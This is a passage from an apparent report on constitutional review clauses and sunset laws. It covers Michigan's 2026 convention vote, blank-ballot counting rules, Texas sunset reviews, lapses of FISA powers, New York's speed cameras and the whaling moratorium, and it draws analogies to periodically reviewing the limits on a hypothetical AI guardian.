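One council in one bitterly divided state is weak evidence, and later events complicate it. The Republicans won control of the assembly and called a convention in 1789 without waiting for the council due in 1790, although the constitution gave the assembly no power to do so. The new constitution of 1790 had two legislative chambers and a governor but no Council of Censors. So the minority that blocked a convention in 1784 kept the old constitution for only six more years. An enforcer that strictly followed the review clause would have stopped the assembly, and the minority could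 have kept blocking a convention for as long as it held just over a third of the council's seats.

Vermont copied the council in its constitution of 1777 and kept it for more than 90 years. Voters elected all 13 censors statewide, and nine censors could call a convention. Most of the councils that sat between 1785 and 1869 called one, which suggests that a two-thirds threshold need not produce deadlock. But the conventions, whose delegates came from the towns, often rejected the censors' proposals. A convention created Vermont's senate in 1836, after earlier conventions had refused to. In 1870 a convention abolished the council, as the last council had recommended, and left the legislature to propose amendments. Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (2026)*, a page in an online encyclopedia of American elections, lists Pennsylvania and Vermont among eight states that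 now make no provision for a constitutional convention.

### A question that returns by itself

In other states, voters decide at fixed intervals whether to hold a convention, and no legislator has to propose the question. Ballotpedia counts 14 states with such a rule. Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island ask every 10 years, and Michigan every 16. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio and Oklahoma are supposed to ask every 20 years, close to the interval Jefferson proposed in 1816.

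These are compulsory reviews with a continuation default. If voters say no, the question returns at the next scheduled date. A yes vote does not end the constitution either. In Michigan, voters would next elect 148 delegates, a majority of the delegates would have to agree on a draft, and a majority of voters would have to approve it. If any step failed, the old constitution would continue. Michigan's voters called a convention in 1866 by about three to one and then rejected its draft by 110,582 votes to 71,733, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History* (2026). The Council took no position on the 2026 question.

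The last conventions to come out of a scheduled vote met in New Hampshire in 1984 and Rhode Island in 1986. No scheduled question has succeeded since. Ballotpedia records 22 convention questions in 13 states from 2000 to 2022, all defeated, with an average of 64 per cent against and 35 per cent in favour. Support was lowest in New York in 2017, at 17 per cent, while New Hampshire's 2002 question came within a point of a majority. In 2024 Rhode Island voters rejected a convention by 287,906 votes to 173,459, according to the state's official results page, *2024 General Election* (2024). Michigan voters' rejection in 2026 was the 24th consecutive defeat since 2000.

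Michigan has put the scheduled question to its voters ten times, and they have approved it only once, in 1866. Voters approved the conventions that wrote the state's 1908 and 1963 constitutions at other times, after the legislature or a citizens' petition had put the question to them. This record suggests that the schedule has achieved nothing there, though the 1958 vote complicates that conclusion.

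### Michigan, November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Michigan voters rejected a proposal for elected delegates to meet in 2027 and draft a general revision of the state constitution. The Associated Press called the result that night. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* gave an early count of 75.6 per cent against and 24.4 per cent in favour, with 16 per cent of votes counted, so the final split may differ somewhat. The Board of State Canvassers, two Democrats and two Republicans, voted unanimously to certify the state's results on 23 November (WKAR, *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout*, 2026). CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results* (2026) lists the convention's defeat among the certified results.

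More than 4.8 million people voted in the election, a midterm record, up from just over 4.5 million in 2022 (Rajkovic, 2026, *Record 4.8 million Michiganders Voted in Midterm Elections*). The 4.8 million includes people who left the convention question blank.

Results in the three earlier votes under the present constitution had moved slowly in the opposite direction, according to figures in the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *General Revision of the Michigan Constitution* (2026).

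| Year | Votes for a convention | Votes against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 640,286 | 2,112,549 | 23% |
| 1994 | 777,779 | 2,008,070 | 28% |
| 2010 | 983,019 | 1,960,573 | 33% |

If the early count is close to the final one, 2026 wiped out most of that gain.

Michigan Public's *The Mids* (2026), a public radio newsletter, found no real movement behind the convention question, which returns at long intervals without anyone asking for it. The most prominent supporter was Matt Hall, the Republican Speaker of the state House, who complained that people had put so much into the constitution that "it doesn't really look like a constitution". Supporters could also argue that a convention would remove repetitive or unenforceable provisions and make larger changes than single amendments allow.

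House (2026), in *Michigan elections*, reported that an opposing coalition of labour, business and advocacy groups had spent nearly $3 million. The opponents argued that a convention would waste public money and let special interests rewrite the constitution, perhaps removing the protection for abortion that voters had added in 2022. An executive of the state Chamber of Commerce warned of "years of uncertainty and gridlock". The expense was a real but modest concern. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan estimated that a convention and the three elections it would require might cost $50 million to $60 million, or roughly $10 to $13 for each person who voted in 2026.

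### When a blank ballot counts as a no

Since 1960 Michigan has counted only the people who answer the convention question. Before that, under a rule dating from the 1850 constitution, a convention needed the approval of a majority of everyone who voted in the election. In 1892, 1898, 1904, 1942, 1948 and 1958, more people voted for a convention than against it, but the question failed under this rule.

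In Michigan's 1958 vote, most people who voted on the question wanted a convention, but the proposal failed. According to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, 821,282 people voted for a convention and 608,365 against. To pass, the question needed support from a majority of the 2,341,829 people who voted in the election, or at least 1,170,915 votes. The 912,182 people who did not vote on the question outnumbered those who voted for a convention, and the rule had the same effect as counting them all as votes against.

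The drafters chose a simple majority, but under such a rule the share of answers a proposal needs rises as more voters skip it. If a fraction *b* of voters leave the question blank, the proposal needs more than 0.5 ÷ (1 − *b*) of the answers. That is more than half if nobody skips it and more than 62.5 per cent if one voter in five does. If half of them skip it, the proposal fails even if everyone else votes yes.

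| Vote | Voters who gave no valid answer | Share of answers needed | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan 1958 | 39% | 82% | 57% |
| Hawaii 1996 | 12% | 57% | 51% |
| Maryland 2010 | 12% | 57% | 54% |

Hawaii's constitution required a majority of "the ballots cast upon such a question", but it was unclear whether that included blank ballots. In November 1996 about 164,000 people voted for a convention, about 160,000 voted against, and some 45,000 left the question blank. Election officials treated the convention as approved. The Hawaii State AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, argued in the state supreme court that a blank ballot was still a ballot cast. The court agreed in 1997. Counting the blanks, only 44 per cent of the 369,000 ballots were in favour, so the convention did not go ahead.

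A group of voters then sued in federal court, arguing that the state had denied them due process because people who skipped the question had no way of knowing that they were helping to defeat it. A district judge ordered a new vote. In 1998 the federal appeals court for the western states reversed that order, holding that the state court's reading of an unclear clause had not made the election fundamentally unfair. By then the legislature had put the question back on the ballot for that November, and this time voters clearly rejected it. The dispute over whether Hawaii's first review had reached a decision had lasted two years.

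Maryland's clause is clearer. It requires a majority of everyone who votes in the election, including those who skip the question. According to Ballotpedia, 48.1 per cent of voters in 2010 supported a convention, 40.3 per cent opposed it, and 11.6 per cent skipped the question. The measure failed even though 54 per cent of those who answered voted yes. It would have passed if about one in six of the people who skipped the question had voted yes.

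The argument for requiring a majority of everyone who votes in the election is that a convention can rewrite the law for the whole state, so a small, enthusiastic group should not be able to call one while most voters are paying little attention. Michigan's next vote gives this argument some support. After the 1958 proposal failed, civic organisations petitioned for an amendment that counted only answers to the question, and voters adopted it in 1960. At a quiet spring election in April 1961, voters approved a convention by 596,433 to 573,012, with about 225,000 fewer votes in favour than in 1958. According to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, the proposal would have failed under the old rule. However, the 1961 vote committed the state only to drafting a constitution, which still needed the voters' approval and received it in 1963.

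Treating silence as opposition seems harder to defend when voters do not know the rule. A Hawaiian who left the question blank may have meant "I don't mind" or "I leave it to people who have studied this". The rule also always favours the default outcome. If Michigan's constitution had been due to lapse in 1958 unless a majority of all voters renewed it, the same 912,182 blanks would have counted towards abolishing it. A world assembly reviewing a guardian's limits would have to decide how to count absent and abstaining members before the first vote, when nobody yet knew whom the choice would help.

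### Oklahoma, where nobody asks

Oklahoma's constitution requires the state to ask voters at least once every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention. The state last asked in 1970. According to Ballotpedia, officials have declined to put the question on the ballot since then, missing the 1990 and 2010 deadlines. The next deadline is 2030.

Officials can ignore the deadline because nothing happens when they miss it. The constitution continues whether voters say no or are never asked. If it had lapsed without a vote, the legislature would have lost its legal basis in 1990, and its members would surely have put the question on the ballot. A continuation default therefore weakens the review, regardless of how people would vote, by removing officials' reason to hold it.

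Legislatures have also failed to act on a yes vote. Iowa's voters approved a convention in 1920, but the legislature never called it. New York's voters overwhelmingly approved one in 1886, but it did not meet until 1894 because the governor and the legislature disagreed over how to choose the delegates. That convention rewrote the clause so that a future yes vote would lead to a convention without the legislature acting. Michigan's clause is similar. If voters had said yes in 2026, the constitution would have set the number of delegates, the districts they came from, and a meeting in Lansing on 5 October 2027. A review clause seems to need that sort of detail if the people responsible for holding the review might prefer not to.

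### Why voters keep refusing

Voters may reject conventions partly because they are content with their constitutions. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan links the state's 1961 vote for a convention to a recession and a growing belief that the state government did not work. The highest share in favour under Michigan's present constitution came in 2010, soon after the recession in which General Motors went bankrupt. But two-thirds still voted no, so hard times alone do not produce a majority for a convention.

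A variant of this explanation is that people can get the changes they want in other ways. The best evidence for it comes from New Hampshire. Until 1964 its constitution could change only through a convention, and the state held them regularly. After the legislature gained the power to propose amendments, voters approved two more conventions and then stopped. Michigan's voters can also amend their constitution piece by piece, as they did on abortion in 2022. On the day they refused a convention, they approved new limits on campaign donations by a wide margin, so they were hardly opposed to all change. But voters adopted 66 amendments to Michigan's previous constitution, and support for a convention rose between 1926 and 1958 while they were doing so. Easy amendment may reduce the demand for a convention, but it did not remove that demand in Michigan.

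Very different groups oppose a convention because they fear its open agenda. A Michigan convention may propose anything that the US constitution allows. In an invented example, a voter values a reform of the state's finances at 10 points and keeping the abortion amendment at 30. She thinks a convention has a 60 per cent chance of delivering the reform and a 25 per cent chance of removing the amendment. On average she expects to gain 6 points and lose 7.5, so she votes no, even though she dislikes the constitution as it stands. Another voter may detest the abortion amendment and make the same calculation about the bargaining rights of unions. A majority could therefore support each of several reforms while a large majority votes against a convention. In New York in 2017, public-sector unions worried about the clause that protects their pensions, and some environmental groups worried about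 the clause that protects the state's forests. Only 17 per cent voted for a convention.

The uncertainty affects supporters too, because they have to take a position a year or more before they know who will control the convention. Matt Hall backed a Michigan convention in January 2026 as the leader of a Republican majority. In November, Democrats won both houses of the legislature. The same districts would have elected the delegates the following June, in partisan contests, so the convention might well have had a Democratic majority.

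Low attention probably matters as well. The question comes up on a schedule, without a scandal or campaign to prompt it, and many voters first see it in the polling booth. Some skip it, and a cautious person who has never heard the case for a convention has good reason to vote no. In an 1816 letter, reproduced in concon.info's *Quotes*, Jefferson described a related problem. He thought "an unorganized call for timely amendment" was unlikely to beat an organised opposition. Michigan fits his description, since the groups with something to lose knew exactly what it was, while the people who might gain from a constitution not yet written did not know they would.

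It is hard to say how much the money mattered. An opposition that spends $3 million and wins three-quarters of an early count might have won without spending anything. The record since 1986 covers small and large states in good years and bad, which suggests a cause more general than any one campaign. The open agenda is the most likely cause because all of these questions shared it. Low attention strengthens its effect by leaving the opponents' warnings unanswered. But nobody has tested this by holding a series of scheduled votes on limited conventions alongside votes on unlimited ones, and the existing votes cannot separate these causes.

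### Is the question still worth asking?

The original argument for the question was that legislators cannot be trusted to open a process that might reduce their own power. George Mason, a delegate to the convention that wrote the US constitution, warned that if amendments needed the national legislature's consent, its members might "refuse their consent" (quoted at concon.info). A scheduled question bypasses legislators, provided that somebody actually puts it on the ballot. It could be worth having even if it goes unused for decades, but only if voters would agree to reopen the constitution when they needed to, and their repeated refusals leave some doubt about that.

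Michigan's 1958 vote is the best evidence that a scheduled question can lead to a new constitution even when the vote fails. The public count showed that 57 per cent of those who answered wanted a convention, but the counting rule blocked it. Petitioners changed the rule within two years, and the state had a new constitution within five. Voters called the convention in a separate vote in 1961, after the scheduled question had shown that a majority wanted one.

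The votes are also a partial answer to Madison's argument about tacit assent. In 2010 nearly two million people in Michigan voted against a convention, which is better evidence of agreement than silence is. How much better depends on why they voted no. The voter who wanted the financial reform but feared for the abortion amendment preferred the existing constitution to the risk of a convention, which is not the same as endorsing it. The ballot gave her no way to say which parts she would have changed.

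A review of an AI guardian's limits could avoid some of this by asking about each limit separately. If the only question were whether to reopen everything, a government that depended on the ban on self-copying machines would vote no to protect it, and another would vote no to protect a ban on engineered viruses. Even if both privately thought that half the remaining limits were obsolete, those limits would continue until the next review. Separate votes would let them end the obsolete limits without putting the others at risk, but would take longer and give governments more chances to trade votes.

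## What happens when laws expire unless legislators renew them?

State constitutions stay in force when voters refuse to reopen them, and Oklahoma's stays in force even when officials never ask them to vote on it. A sunset clause instead ends a law on a set date unless its supporters get it renewed, as Jefferson wanted in 1789. American legislatures have attached these clauses to licensing boards, tax breaks, spying powers and traffic cameras, but very few of those laws have expired on schedule.

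### Colorado's law and the states that copied it

The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed something close to Jefferson's rule in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). He wanted the law establishing each government agency to expire after five to ten years, so that legislators would have to look at how the agency had used its powers. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group. The law set end dates for the state's regulatory boards, and the legislature had to re-create any board it wanted to keep. By 1981, 35 other states had passed sunset laws.

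Early reviews saved little money. By one widely repeated count, Colorado spent about $212,000 reviewing its first 13 agencies and ended three, whose combined budgets were less than $7,000 a year. The boards that matter have people who benefit from them and defend them. A licensed barber gains from a board that keeps out unlicensed rivals and will write to his senator to protect it, while his customers pay a little more for each haircut and probably don't know the board exists.

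Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that about a third of the 36 states that had passed sunset laws had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and attracted heavy lobbying. The survey explains why states gave up the reviews, but it cannot show how agencies would have behaved without them.

### How Texas reviews its agencies

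Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it. A Sunset Advisory Commission of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public reviews about 130 agencies, each roughly every 12 years. The agency first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then spend several months examining the agency, starting with whether the state needs it, and publish their recommendations. After a public hearing, the commission votes on the recommendations, and a legislator files a bill to continue the agency with the agreed changes. If the bill fails, the agency ends on 1 September, though it has a year to wind up its affairs.

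By the commission's own count, Texas has ended about 40 agencies outright since 1977 and merged or transferred about 50 more. The legislature has adopted around 80 per cent of the changes the commission has recommended since 2001. The commission has an interest in looking useful, but its figures suggest that a review with a permanent staff can change agencies even though it seldom ends them.

In 2017 five Texas agencies were due to expire, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Few people wanted doctors to go unlicensed, and a short bill would have extended all five agencies. In May, conservative members of the House stalled until a procedural deadline passed, which killed the House's extension bill. The Senate had another bill that could extend the agencies, but Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, held it back to make the House accept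 limits on property taxes and a bill restricting which public toilets transgender people could use. Joe Straus, the Speaker of the House, refused, and the session ended without an extension.

In July, Governor Greg Abbott called the legislators back. He put the five agencies first on the agenda and promised to add 19 other subjects, including toilets, once the Senate had passed the extension. Legislators gave the agencies two more years, and the toilet bill died in the House. Patrick had won a second attempt at his bill by threatening an outcome he didn't want. The winding-up year probably made it easier for Straus to refuse, because doctors would have kept their licensing board until the following summer.

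### How much reviewing takes place

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that a temporary law splits a decision into two stages, so that legislators can learn from the first before they take the second. But the law's supporters have to get it passed again each time it expires, and whether that extra work is worthwhile depends on how much legislators learn in between. In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov found that Israel's parliament seldom used temporary laws as the theory recommends, with a plan to gather evidence and weigh it before renewal.

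Under Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020, the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to continue the act's temporary provisions. In September 2020 members had 90 minutes to debate an act of more than 100 sections, and they renewed the provisions by 330 votes to 24. They could only accept or reject the provisions as a whole, so members could not vote against the detention powers without also voting against sick pay. Michigan's voters faced the same difficulty when the ballot asked them whether to reopen the entire constitution.

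Legislators renew some expiring laws routinely. Congress created a tax credit for research spending in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. The credit lapsed repeatedly, but Congress nearly always restored it retroactively, leaving only a one-year gap that began in July 1995. Other laws expire without ending the activities they authorize, because an agency may spend whatever money Congress gives it in the annual budget. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2024), counted $516 billion of spending in a single year on activities whose authorizing laws had expired.

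A law can also lapse when most legislators support it. In 2003 Israel passed a one-year law that denied residency to most Palestinians from the occupied territories who married Israelis. The parliament renewed it every year until July 2021, when the vote tied 59 to 59 and the law expired. Benjamin Netanyahu's party had always backed the law, but it had just gone into opposition and voted against renewal to embarrass the new government. The interior minister, Ayelet Shaked, told her officials to keep holding up applications, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the ministry could not enforce an expired law. The parliament passed the law again in March 2022.

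### Two lapses in American surveillance law

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, gave investigators many new powers and put an end date on 16 of them. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. It kept renewing the other two, along with a third power from 2004, usually with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using one of these three powers to collect records of most phone calls in the United States.

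The next deadline was 1 June 2015. The House had voted by 338 to 88 to renew the powers and end the bulk collection, while the Senate's leaders wanted a plain extension. Senator Rand Paul refused to allow a quick vote on either, and the powers lapsed. The NSA did stop collecting, because the court order behind the programme expired on the same day as the law. On 2 June the Senate passed the House's bill by 67 to 32, and the court then let the collection resume for a six-month changeover. After the lapse, supporters of a plain extension had two reasons to give up. The powers were no longer in force to be extended, and a federal appeals court had ruled in May that the law had never authorised the programme.

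The powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal by a large majority four days earlier, and in May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16. President Trump threatened a veto, House leaders dropped the final vote, and five years later the powers were still expired. Investigators could still use them for any investigation or offence that had begun before the deadline. Congress set no end date for this exception, so an investigation opened in 2019 could support new court orders indefinitely.

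### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed American agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect the messages of Americans who write to those targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. Congress had extended the power regularly since 2008, sometimes with short-term measures such as a defence bill that moved the deadline from the end of 2023 to April 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The next renewal expired on 20 April 2026.

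| 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 April | Renewal for five years, then for 18 months | Both failed in the House |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Renewal for three years | Passed the House, 235–191 |
| 30 April | Extension to 12 June | Passed, 261–111 in the House |
| 5 June | Taking up the three-year renewal | Failed in the Senate, 47–52 |
| 11 June | Another short extension | Failed in the House, 198–218 |

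Each group that withheld its votes wanted something different. Some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement, and 19 of them voted against the June extension, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). All but seven House Democrats refused to supply the missing votes after Trump chose Bill Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, as acting head of the intelligence services. Five days after the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill, which had nothing to do with spying. The three-year bill that the Senate rejected also contained an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

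The agencies kept collecting after the power lapsed, although supporters had warned that the government would go blind without it. The surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time and had last done so in March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the act of 2008 keeps every existing order and directive in effect until its own expiry date, and keeps the protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. A similar clause had already survived a challenge. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, pointed out before the deadline that the court had ordered Yahoo to comply when it refused to obey a directive in 2008, after Section 702's predecessor had expired and before Congress had enacted Section 702.

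Not everybody was sure that this would work again. Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, expected litigation and feared that collection might stop for a time, as Shutt reported in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. By November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, was able to testify that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected. He still wanted a renewal, because he thought that companies might start to refuse. (Banner and Backbone takes his testimony from The Intercept, a news site.)

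The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the transition clause let the agencies continue for nine months, until the court's approval ended on 17 March 2027. In 2015 the phone-records programme had stopped at once. The extra time also removed the reason to hurry. A month after the lapse, Roll Call found that members of Congress had moved on to other business, and one Republican described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Democrats had said they could support a renewal once the Senate confirmed a permanent intelligence director, but the law was still not renewed after it confirmed Clayton on 28 July. In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were pressing for a renewal before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics opposed one without major reforms (Sledge, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers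 Before New Congress* (2026)).

If nothing passes by March, the older 1978 law will apply again. The government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets would presumably fail that test. In June, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

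It is unclear how much the deadlines improved scrutiny of the programme. The FBI's searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. When Congress renewed the power in 2024, it wrote the bureau's procedures for approving such searches into law, but the bureau had adopted them before the deadline, so the renewal cannot explain the whole fall. In 2026 legislators lacked some of the most useful evidence, including a ruling of 17 March in which the surveillance court reportedly criticised search filters that let analysts bypass the 2024 rules. On 30 April, the day the second stopgap passed, Wyden read out a letter in which the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the ruling within 15 days, apparently as a concession to him, but the ruling did not arrive. The government also missed a legal deadline of 13 September, according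 to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Officials who want a renewal have little reason to publish a critical report before the vote.

The same question would arise about an AI guardian's orders that are still in force when a limit lapses. If the guardian closed a laboratory for ten years for breaking a limit, and that limit lapsed a year later, the review clause would have to specify whether the laboratory could reopen.

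### Editing embryos and postponing the AI Act

The United States restricts heritable editing of human embryos through a clause that Congress must renew every year. Since December 2015, the spending law for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has forbidden the agency to spend money on acknowledging any application for a trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The law treats such an application as never received. This keeps such trials from starting by default, because researchers may normally start a drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives their application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reading the applications, the trials could have begun after 30 days.

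Lawyers call a clause like this a rider because it is attached to a bill about something else. Formally, it expires with each year's spending law. But Congress has to fund the government, and members who dislike the rider must either get a committee to remove it or vote against the whole bill. In 2019, a few months after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft, but the full committee put it back. The rider therefore continues much as a permanent law would, and Congress rarely debates it on its merits. It also blocks trials of mitochondrial replacement, which Britain has allowed since 2015 as a way to prevent some inherited diseases. A more careful review might well treat that technique separately.

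The European Union's AI Act has the opposite default, because its duties begin on fixed dates unless legislators intervene. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, were due to meet rules on risk management, record keeping and human oversight from 2 August 2026. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until the standards were ready, with a final date after which the duties would apply regardless.

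The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for others. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which had little to do with the delay. Bills with a deadline tend to attract such additions, and most legislators probably welcomed these. Without an agreement, companies would have had to follow the rules without the standards. The drafters in 2024 had underestimated how long the preparations would take by more than a year.

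### New York's speed cameras

In July 2018 a machine-enforced rule expired because legislators did not vote on renewing it. A 2013 New York State law let New York City try speed cameras in 20 school zones until 30 August 2018. A 2014 amendment raised the number to 140 but expired earlier, on 25 July 2018. The cameras photographed cars travelling more than 10 miles an hour over the limit during school hours, and the city sent their owners a $50 ticket. The city had issued more than 4,679,000 of these tickets since 2014, according to Streetsblog's *Speed Cameras Can No Longer Issue Tickets* (2018).

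City officials thought the cameras worked. On the day of the lapse, the New York City Mayor's Office reported in *Mayor de Blasio: Children at Risk* (2018) that tickets at a typical camera had fallen by 63 per cent between 2014 and 2016 and that injuries at camera locations had fallen by 17 per cent. About 81 per cent of the owners who received one ticket did not receive another. The city put cameras where speeding was common, and some of those places would have had fewer crashes the next year anyway, so the cameras may have caused less of the fall in injuries than the city thought. The fall in tickets is harder to explain without the cameras.

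A bill to keep the 140 zones, add 150 and extend the programme to 2022 passed the state Assembly. It needed 32 votes in the Senate and had 34 co-sponsors there in July and 35 by mid-August, but the Senate's leaders never brought it to a vote. Its Assembly sponsor, Deborah Glick, said that she had already cut back the expansion to satisfy Republican opponents. The Republicans controlled the Senate with the help of Simcha Felder, a Democrat who sat with them and wanted the state to station police officers at schools as part of any deal. The session ended in June, the senators refused to return, and Governor Andrew Cuomo had not used his power to call a special session by the deadline, as Gothamist's *City Will Keep Collecting Data From Toothless Speed Cameras* (2018) reported.

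Jefferson had complained that a faction could keep a bad law in force by blocking its repeal, but in Albany a few leaders ended a popular law by blocking its renewal, even though a majority had signed on to the bill. The deadlocks in Pennsylvania's Council of Censors were different because too few members wanted change to reach the threshold.

At 5.30 p.m. on 25 July, the cameras in 120 zones stopped producing tickets. Twenty mobile units remained in use under the 2013 law, and the city could move them daily so that drivers would not know where they were. Another 20 mobile units went into a garage. The remaining 100 cameras kept measuring speeds, and Polly Trottenberg, the city's transport commissioner, hoped their data would eventually persuade the Senate.

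By 10 August these cameras had recorded 132,253 drivers going more than 10 miles an hour over the limit in school hours, none of whom received a ticket, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio Announces That Since Lapse of Speed-Camera Law* (2018). That is about 11,000 drivers each weekday and about $6.6 million in unsent tickets. The mayor presented the number of speeding drivers as proof that the lapse had made the streets more dangerous, but the announcement gave no count from the same cameras before 25 July, so it does not show whether speeding had increased.

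The city resumed ticketing without the state legislature's approval. The cameras record number plates, but the city needs state vehicle records to identify the owners. Cuomo issued an emergency order telling the motor vehicles department to share those records, and the City Council passed a law authorising the cameras. Mayor Bill de Blasio signed it on 4 September, 41 days after the lapse and a day before 1.1 million children went back to school. Ticketing resumed immediately at 140 schools, and the city planned to add 150 more (New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio Signs Speed Cameras Legislation* (2018)). Cuomo called the move "an extraordinary action for an extraordinary situation" and said the Senate should still pass the bill.

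Most New Yorkers who followed the dispute were probably glad that the governor acted. But the programme stayed lapsed only as long as he allowed it, and a governor could have used the same order to revive a programme that most legislators opposed.

When the cameras' authority to enforce the speed limit expired, the limit itself stayed in force, and police officers could still stop speeding drivers throughout August. A world that had handed enforcement entirely to a guardian might have no officers left to take over. The city kept the cameras running and monitoring drivers, partly so that it could put them back into service "at a moment's notice", as WNYC's *NYC Speed Camera Program Expires* (2018) put it. The cameras stopped issuing tickets because city officials obeyed the deadline. This report considers later whether a guardian with a clock in its software would do the same.

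Democrats won control of the state Senate that November. In 2019 the legislature authorised cameras in 750 school zones under a law that also had an end date. Legislators renewed it before it expired, in 2022 and again in 2025.

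## What happens to international limits when governments cannot agree on their future?

New York's governor and city council got the speed cameras issuing tickets again within six weeks. Governments that disagree with one another have no such authority above them. They also tend to make their agreements hard to change, sometimes requiring every member's consent, so deadlock is common and a default can determine the outcome for decades. Five agreements made between 1964 and 2015 dealt with this in different ways.

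| Agreement | What a decision required | What followed if there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim agreement (1964) | A new agreement among the members | The interim agreement continued |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | A majority of all parties | The treaty did not specify |
| Ban on commercial whaling (1982) | Three-quarters of members voting | The ban continues |
| Ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions (1998) | Consensus | The ban ends |
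| Lifting of UN sanctions on Iran (2015) | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Sanctions return, once a party has complained |

### A whaling ban that was meant to be temporary

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which governments founded under a 1946 convention to manage whale hunting, voted to set every commercial catch limit at zero. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Changing the commission's rulebook, called the Schedule, takes three-quarters of the yes and no votes, so the proposal passed with one vote to spare. The zero limits applied from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The commission also agreed to keep the ban under review and, "by 1990 at the latest", to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other limits.

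Several governments that backed the ban on commercial whaling called it temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes Spain's delegate, who described it as "just a temporary interruption of the activity", and a 1981 British statement that the government had in mind a moratorium and not a permanent ban. Joji Morishita, a fisheries scientist who has represented Japan at the International Whaling Commission, argues that the commission was supposed to start setting catch limits again once the scientific work was done. He is probably right about what those delegates intended. But the text only obliged the commission to "consider" new limits. It did not specify what should happen if members could not agree, and the words "and thereafter" kept the limits at zero in the meantime.

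By 1990 the commission's scientists had assessed only some of the stocks. In July 1992 members agreed to a compromise that kept the ban until the following April, and the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) described whaling as a step closer to resuming. In 1994 the commission accepted a formula for calculating safe catches but refused to use it until members had agreed on a system of inspection. Its annual report for 2000 (International Whaling Commission (2000)) shows that governments were still sending written comments on a draft. Meanwhile, keeping the ban in place took almost no work. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) records that nobody had modified the zero limits and that the commission simply replaced the dates in its tables with those of the next season.

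In 2006, members meeting on St Kitts voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The moratorium stayed in place because setting a catch limit above zero would have taken 49 of the 65 votes, so 17 members were enough to block a change.

In 2010, a compromise proposed by the commission's chair and vice-chair failed. Whaling countries would have accepted much smaller catches for ten years, and the commission would have authorised those catches while leaving the ban in the Schedule. Morishita blames the failure on campaigners and newspapers who told the public that the plan would lift the ban. He may underrate the case against the plan. Governments that opposed whaling could keep the existing ban without conceding anything, and they had reason to fear that ten years of authorised whaling would become permanent. But because the plan failed, whalers went on killing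 more animals than they would have under it.

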